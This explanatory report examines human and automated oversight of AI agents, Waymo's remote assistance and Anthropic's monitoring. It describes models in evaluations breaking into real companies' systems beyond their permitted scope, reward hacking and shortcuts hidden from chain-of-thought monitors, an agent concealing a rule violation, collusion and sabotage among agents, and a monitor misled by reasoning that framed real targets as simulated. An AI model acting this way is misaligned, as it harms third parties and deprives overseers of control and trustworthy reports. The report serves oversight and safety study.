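A programmer who has to take shortcuts could take better ones. The insurer could have a second agent write tests from the original requirements without seeing the code, so that the tests wouldn't share the first agent's misunderstandings. A person could then check a short list of what the tests cover for missing requirements, such as refunds, which is easier than finding the faulty line in several hundred.

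### Whether supervision wears down the supervisor

Good review depends on skill, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually destroys that skill. They build on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge about the "irony of automation." When a machine takes over the routine work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening. But they remain responsible for the unusual cases the machine can't handle, which require the most skill. People who learn their trade with agents may never acquire the skill.

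They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. AI developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired supervisors approve anything that sounds confident, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simple plans that hide the difficulties. These would be even easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals would be even less reliable.

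The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from reviewing an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that programming skill matters for oversight. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with agents made no clear difference. The study didn't follow participants over time, so it can't show whether using agents had weakened their skills.

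Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, some of which deliberately slow the supervisor down. A reviewer might write down what they would do before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does my approval rest on?" Others save attention for decisions that need it. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, and software could check anything that doesn't require judgement.

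Employers would have responsibilities too. They could schedule breaks and shorter shifts, and stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve. They could also have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. If each of the insurer's reviewers spent three hours every two weeks processing claims or writing code themselves, they would lose 5% of their reading time, or about 11 of the team's 216 daily readings. That loss seems acceptable, although nobody has shown that three hours is enough.

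Mitchell and colleagues also recommend seeded tests and tracking how quickly people review, but they acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that someone is timing them may also leave a page open longer without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for someone to assess, whereas an agent acts, and its supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They also dispute the objection that better explanations will solve the problem, because judging an explanation takes the skills that are fading, and a wrong explanation can mislead.

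A different answer is to use automated checks instead of relying on human attention for work that people do badly. Anthropic's experiment supports this. Programmers also get little useful practice from approving 97% of requests, so they would probably lose little expertise if those prompts were removed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks too, so there is no real conflict with them on this point.

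But automation doesn't remove the irony, because Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People therefore keep the most dangerous decisions while seeing fewer of the ordinary ones. They may handle these decisions well, since a rare prompt that a classifier flags as suspicious deserves more attention than the hundredth routine one. Anthropic's testers saw mostly harmless prompts, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with only the suspicious ones. Testing this would be straightforward and would show whether keeping a person as the final check is worthwhile.

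In the experiment, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the tester and the classifier. Better prompts and more practice might reduce that number, but some dangerous commands will always look harmless. Willison's response is to run agents without access to the data or tools they would need to do serious damage. For example, an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if a person or a classifier approves the command.

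## Waymo's remote staff and its fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has its cars ask people for help only when a situation is ambiguous, so a small staff can support a large fleet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Claude Code's old permission prompts, by contrast, interrupted users constantly, although nearly all the commands needing approval were harmless.

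Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). It wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). At February's ratio, it would then need about 470 people on duty. It may need fewer, because Waymo says its cars have been sending fewer help requests per mile.

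### What the remote staff can do

In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo described how its cars request help from remote staff. The car sends a question to a shared pool of staff, and software assigns it to someone who is free and has the right training. That person usually answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others may require the person to suggest a path around an obstacle.

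The car's software does the driving and decides whether to use advice from Waymo's remote staff. In one of Waymo's examples, a remote assistant suggests a path, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The staff don't steer, brake, or watch the cars for signs of trouble.

The one exception is a specially trained US team that can make a car stopped in a lane of a fast road creep onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February, Waymo had done this only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control. It told Markey that, as a last resort, they may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

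Waymo's design spares its staff the long, uneventful watching that made Mackworth's observers miss things. It also saves them reading time because they start with a specific question, whereas the insurer's reviewers need ten minutes to work out what happened in a transcript.

Companies set different shift lengths for this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, a small operator of driverless shuttles, keeps shifts under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company published evidence on how its staff's accuracy changes during a shift.

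None of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would say how often their staff step in, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but its other numbers put an upper limit on the average time staff spend on each trip. With 70 people on duty around the clock, Waymo has about 11,800 staff hours a week. Its cars made about 400,000 trips a week, so staff would average about 1.8 minutes per trip if they were never idle.

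Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers. They can do this because they often send a question while they can still proceed. An agent could work the same way by asking about a doubtful invoice early and processing others until a reviewer replies.

### The span-of-control formula

Researchers who study human-robot teams use two quantities to estimate how many machines one person can support. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without help. Interaction time is how long a person takes to help it, including the time to understand the problem.

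machines per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine needs one minute of help after every 49 minutes alone, one person can support 49/1 + 1 = 50 machines. The "+ 1" is the machine that the person is helping while the other 49 work.

Better software doesn't always increase the number of vehicles one person can supervise. Motional, another of the companies Markey questioned, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026. If improvements like this remove mostly the easy questions, the remaining ones may take longer to answer. If the neglect time doubled to 98 minutes and the average interaction time also doubled, to two minutes, one person could still supervise only 50 vehicles (98/2 + 1).

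The insurer has about 833 agents for each reviewer. If each answer took one minute, an agent would have to work alone for 832 minutes, or nearly 14 hours, between questions for the reviewer to keep up. If each answer required ten minutes of reading, the agent would have to work alone for about 139 hours.

### Why the average misleads

At the limit of 50 machines, the person is busy every minute, so the formula works only if each request arrives just as the last one ends. Suppose instead that each of 50 cars needs help for one minute in every 50, at random times. In any given minute, there is a 36% chance that no car needs help and a 26% chance that at least two do. A company would need three people to cover all the requests at least 95% of the time.

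A shared pool reduces this problem. With 3,500 such cars, an average of 70 would need help at once, and the number would be 84 or lower about 95% of the time. The company would need enough people for only 20% more cars than the average, instead of three times the average. This is a good reason to let any qualified person answer any car, as Waymo does, rather than assign each person a fixed group.

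But pooling works only if the cars need help for unrelated reasons. If one event makes hundreds of them need help at once, a 20% margin is far too small.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and some traffic lights went dark as early as noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

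In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with the signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

During the worst 11 hours, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by slow answers.

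Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, but the formula shows how a surge can overwhelm the staff. Suppose 400 of the cars were in the area at once, and each normally needed one minute of help after every 49 minutes without it. Eight people could support them. If the dark signals cut the neglect time to four minutes, each person could support only five cars, and the 400 would need 80 people. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 on duty for its whole fleet.

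Delays can also spread from one car to the next. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before another could move. A person who answers each request separately may not see that one car is blocking another.

The surge also delayed people who needed to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had slowed its answers both to its cars and on the hotline, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority. A company needs a separate line, with its own staff, for people reporting that a machine is causing harm.

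Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, thought the cars' software had not failed and called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). The timing supports this view. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, although its cars' early success gave it less reason to worry. It then took almost an hour to suspend the service.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when confirmation requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Reducing them saves staff time but also removes a check on the cars' decisions, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars handle dark signals safely alone.

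Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available cars, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars is particularly useful because it works even if no more staff are available.

What a machine does when nobody replies also matters. Aurora says its trucks then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that waits at an intersection may avoid a crash but can block an ambulance. An agent can usually wait safely before making a payment, but waiting halfway through a database change may be unsafe. Agents should therefore ask before they start work that they can't safely pause.

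### A wrong answer about a school bus

A quick answer from remote staff can still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so state law required drivers to stop. The car passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

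The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, and nobody crashed.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That seems right, though the assurances may be more reliable for some kinds of advice than others. The car can use its own sensors to check that a path suggested by a person is clear, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a factual question it asked because it was unsure.

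The office also asks whether the remote assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff without US licences are in the Philippines. Waymo's median one-way delay for its US centres is about 0.15 seconds, which would hardly matter with a bus standing still. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

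A second opinion might have helped. A wrong "no" put children at risk, while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car briefly, so Waymo could accept "yes" from one person but require two people to agree on "no." If each person wrongly said "no" 2% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only 0.04% of the time. But they would see the same video and might make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. The insurer could use the same rule when an agent asks whether the customer has approved a payment.

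Companies can also check answers afterwards. Waymo logs every interaction and regularly audits the logs. Supervisors use sampled cases to coach staff, and anyone who makes a mistake loses their certification until they have had more training. This makes Waymo's staff more accountable than most programmers who approve an agent's commands. However, instant decertification could discourage staff from reporting their own mistakes, so Waymo can't rely on self-reports.

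### Problems the car doesn't report

Remote staff can help only if the car requests it. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not request help, and if the fault is in software that every car runs, the others may not either.

Waymo's trouble on freeways may be an example. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, the company recorded 11 incidents involving closed lanes, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or an injury, but California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had already recalled thousands of cars after some drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Neither account mentions any requests for help. Either the cars requested help and the staff gave bad advice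 or answered too late, or the cars never requested it and more staff would have made no difference.

Suppose a car recognises 80% of the situations it would otherwise mishandle, and the staff answer 95% of its questions correctly. Together they prevent 76% of the mistakes. Even perfect staff would raise that only to 80%, because the car wouldn't ask for help with the other 20%. The company could make its cars ask at a lower level of doubt, but this would shorten the neglect time. Each person could then support fewer cars, and a surge of questions would be more likely.

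AI agents can also fail to ask a person when they should. The coding agent in Zhang's example deleted a test without asking, and an agent willing to fake a reviewer's approval may not ask even when it has recognised a problem.

To find the questions an agent should have asked but didn't, a company has to examine work in which the agent asked for nothing, or use evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Auditing the answers to the questions it did ask won't reveal them. In Austin, school buses carry cameras that record vehicles failing to stop, and the school district reported a series of incidents in which Waymo cars passed its stopped buses. The insurer's nearest equivalents to those cameras are bank statements and customer complaints.

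## Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

School bus cameras let Austin check Waymo's cars without relying on the cars themselves. Mathematics has an even better outside check, a program that tests every step of a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic used such a program to check work that no reviewer could have read.

### A proof too long to read

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company, had Claude write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents did the work. They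 worked largely on their own and finished in 11 days. In that time they wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Peng couldn't have read all that, because 11 days without sleep would have allowed only about 0.07 seconds a line. Peng didn't need to, because Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from definitions, axioms or theorems it has already checked. Reading a random sample would have been a poor substitute, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

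A person still has to check that the agents proved the right theorem. The statement is only a few lines of Lean, and the person has to confirm that it means the same as Fermat's Last Theorem, that its definitions are the normal ones, and that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms, which Lean can list. Anthropic also shared the proof with Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who in 2024 had launched a community effort to do the same job. Buzzard called the achievement extraordinary.

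In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents, and it took 30 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Imperatrice's *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (2026) reports that one agent led the other 999 and no human directed them.

Lean checks an agent's proof, but not the commands the agent ran while writing it. An agent could prove a theorem correctly and also delete another team's files, copy a password or connect to a system outside the project. The 1,000 agents had general-purpose tools and a shared database, so Anthropic used several layers of safety controls. Groups of agents also create their own risks. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in Anthropic's experiments on swarms of Claude agents.

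Software can't verify most of the insurer's work the way Lean verifies a proof. It can check that a payment matches the approved amount, but not whether the claim should have been approved.

### What the Risk Report covers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses how likely the company's models are to cause catastrophic harm. One danger it considers is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

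The report's appendix on monitoring separates checks that run after an agent acts from checks that can block an action. In the after-the-fact checks, an AI model reviews transcripts and a second stage filters what it flags. The blocking checks include sandboxes, automated review of changes to infrastructure code, and, for some of the most autonomous agents, the classifier used in Claude Code's auto mode.

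Coverage had serious gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations (the tests it runs on models), especially those involving outside companies. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated checks afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Risk Report also discusses an instance of unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks. These gaps are the same kind of failure as TD's missing email accounts. By September, Anthropic said that its after-the-fact monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents.

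Anthropic has also had trouble with human follow-up. It trains its models on artificial tasks called environments, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat. Monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each one was acceptable, and by spring 2026 staff were creating environments faster than the company could vet them. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

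Anthropic stopped adding to the work, whereas Velocity Clearing had let its backlog grow. That was expensive for Anthropic, but it is about the only remedy that doesn't depend on hiring or a better monitor. It couldn't correct reviewers' bad decisions. They had dismissed some flagged environments as false alarms, so flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

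### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's worst known incidents happened in evaluations that it had monitored lightly. To measure how well a model can hack, Anthropic gives it a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four cases the model broke into real organisations' systems instead.

An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the test environments involved. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

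| Claude model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model recognised that the target was real and stopped |
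| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed any of this as it happened. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this disclosure prompted the company to search its records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day, and by 24 July had found the first three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

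Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not detected the intrusions either. Mythos 5 had published its software on a public registry, which automatically removed it within an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone to the agent responsible.

Anthropic found the incidents in the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs, about one in 23,500, caused harm. A 1% random sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them, so Anthropic was right to use an automated search.

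But the search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records to share with the evaluation group METR. The incident had happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Four known cases are a small test, though, since a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The search may also do worse on other kinds of incidents, because its designers knew what those four looked like.

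In the January incident, nobody was alerted when the agent tried to quit. It had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible, and it tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The agent tried to quit seven more times, and in the meantime it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a stranger's machine. Waymo has people to answer its cars when they ask for help. Here, a rule that paged someone whenever an agent tried and failed to quit might have prevented the whole incident, without anyone having to judge the agent's behaviour.

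### How much time a supervisor would have had

Live monitoring could have prevented much of the harm, but the time available to intervene varied greatly. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic has published the order of the main events.

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30 of 1,881 but didn't publish the software that other systems installed until about action 1,400. If its actions were evenly spaced, a supervisor had at least seven hours to step in. A supervisor had much less time with Opus 4.7. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it found the real company at action 1,816 of 2,074 and started downloading users' email addresses 25 actions later. That took between 7 and 25 minutes if the actions in that run were also evenly spaced.

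For comparison, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A response at that speed would have stopped Mythos 5 in time, but Opus 4.7 would probably have taken the data before anyone intervened. Most of OpenAI's delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would barely have helped. The reviewer may have needed time to understand the problem, or permission to stop the run.

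Anthropic tested several of its existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents and measured the share of the model's actions that each would have flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop customers from hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| After-the-fact monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model described the harm |

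The first row is the least useful, although it looks best. Those classifiers flag almost any hacking, and the exercise's instructions alone triggered them. Anthropic doesn't use them there because they would also have stopped legitimate tests.

The auto-mode classifier would probably have stopped two of the three attacks. The third looked much like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions to allow those.

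The after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half the actions. Even 1% of 1,881 actions is about 19 flags, which might have been enough for someone to notice if software had totaled the flags for each run. But if harmless runs of that length produce a similar number, a reviewer would have had no reason to single out this one.

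Since July, Anthropic has built a live monitor for evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but the company built it in response to them, so this is limited evidence that it would catch others. The design is still sensible because it doesn't depend on a reviewer responding within seven minutes.

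Preventing the incidents would have been simpler still, since Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to confirm that the exercise can be solved, and to tell the model which systems are off limits.

Written limits can become less effective as a run continues. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a run with 1,881 actions may therefore have little effect by the end, whereas a sealed network would still work.

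### METR's review of the Risk Report

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

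That distinction matters because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable. An insurer might tolerate a badly supervised clerk who can approve payments up to $50, but it would need a better reason for confidence before raising the limit to $50,000.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The same problem arises when a reviewer with an unknown catch rate finds nothing wrong in a sample. If Anthropic would have rated the risk "low" even if it had been higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk was low.

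METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't assess the examples, but METR's conclusion is a reason for caution about any company's public description of its monitoring, since the company chooses what to leave out.

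Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's report, without testing the monitors or examining transcripts themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. It commented on the draft, and METR made minor changes in response but kept all its conclusions.

Anthropic had by then conceded in its August and September posts that its monitoring had some of these weaknesses, and had promised to make the after-the-fact monitor harder to mislead. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analyses (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

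### Why someone else has to test the figures

A company can honestly misjudge how well it supervises its own agents. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since Claude Opus 4.6. That may well have been true, but nobody at the company knew that an early version of that model had broken into a stranger's machine in January.

Anthropic's first account of the July incidents also needed correcting. Anthropic had described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and was somewhat reassured that the research model had decided to stop. In September it said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. When it replayed the research model's run from the point where the model had backed away, the model did so again only about 5% of the time. Anthropic had written the first account in a single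 week, and it published the correction itself.

Brokerage firms have outside examiners partly for this reason. The misleading emails at Great Point came to light only after a regulator's request. The firm's totals showed every alert reviewed and closed, so anyone who saw only those totals would have thought the system was well run. An examiner can ask for the emails themselves.

Something similar happened at Anthropic when staff had to assemble transcripts for an outside review by METR. They found the set that their own search had missed, and so discovered the fourth incident before METR had started work.

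Outside testers have also found problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. This incident was separate from the four that Anthropic found.

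METR has tested agent monitoring at two companies, including Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks playing the part of a misbehaving agent. METR (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to succeed because they do much of their planning in writing that monitors can read. This conclusion depends on how accurately that writing reflects the models' reasoning.

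METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal traffic from agents running its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The other 6% to 25% could never have triggered an alert, so the very low number of alerts OpenAI has reported may partly reflect this gap in coverage. METR also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

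These tests resemble a regulator's examination more than a review of a company's report does, but METR isn't a regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

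The point about authority seems the strongest. Nearly every brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes an examination can't leave FINRA and stay in business. FINRA can also fine the firm, while METR can only publish what it finds. The criticism of METR's independence is also reasonable, though a captive reviewer would be unlikely to reach the verdict METR did on the Risk Report.

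In November METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much greater access this time and could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and to describe it in general terms, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

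A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer can thus accept a company's overall risk rating and still disagree about whether a warning should have been triggered.

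The insurer is too small to interest METR, but it could ask its internal auditors or a consultancy to do a similar job. They should choose transcripts from a list the monitoring team didn't compile, such as the AI provider's bill, and run seeded tests without telling the reviewers or the people who maintain the monitor. They should also time how long it takes someone to pause the agent after the first alert, because OpenAI lost two and a half hours at that stage. They should report their findings to an executive who doesn't run the agents, for the same reason FINRA doesn't let supervisors report to the people they supervise.

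## Where AI agents differ from brokers

In October 2026 Google disclosed that one of its training runs had accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. During the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write while they reason.

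Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more figures from Google's safety report. Words about shortcuts appeared 61% less often, but the features of a solution that usually go with a shortcut became 26% more common, so the model's behavior hadn't improved. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small, and Google didn't use it in any production model.

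Training of this kind makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a grader takes off marks for visible shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

A lexicon of suspicious phrases would have raised far fewer alerts by the end of Google's run, and a supervisor might have thought the problem was going away. A monitor that caught 90% of the shortcuts the model mentioned, and none of the others, would have gone from catching 80% of all shortcuts to catching 57%. Keeping the lexicon secret, as FINRA advises, doesn't help if training has already penalised the same words.

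### How much written reasoning reveals

Reasoning can also become uninformative even when nobody penalises it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks with faulty scoring. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the scoring rewarded answers that exceeded it. The trained models exceeded the limit every time, sometimes writing three times as much as allowed, while their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating on average.

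That monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. Counting the words in each answer would have caught every long one. The result therefore shows the risk of relying on reasoning alone, as a hurried reviewer might. With an 18% catch rate, the insurer's reviewers would have only about a 32% chance on the first day of finding a daily fault shared by 500 agents.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and describe what the scoring seemed to favour, and added the description to the instructions during training. The trained models then discussed the faulty goal openly, and the monitor's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Only a company that trains models can do this, so the insurer would have to ask its supplier.

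Experiments like this may well make reasoning look less useful than it is. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that many such studies use tasks the model could do without writing anything down. On a hard enough task, the model needs its written reasoning as working memory, so the important steps have to appear there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, found the same pattern in cheating, which models often reveal when it takes several steps but often don't when it is simple. At the insurer, an elaborate fraud would probably leave traces in the reasoning, but sending a file to the wrong customer might not, because it takes no planning.

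Sometimes a problem shows only in the agent's reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that broke an explicit rule and concealed this from the user, but discussed both the rule and the concealment in its reasoning. More generally, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that saw an agent's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions.

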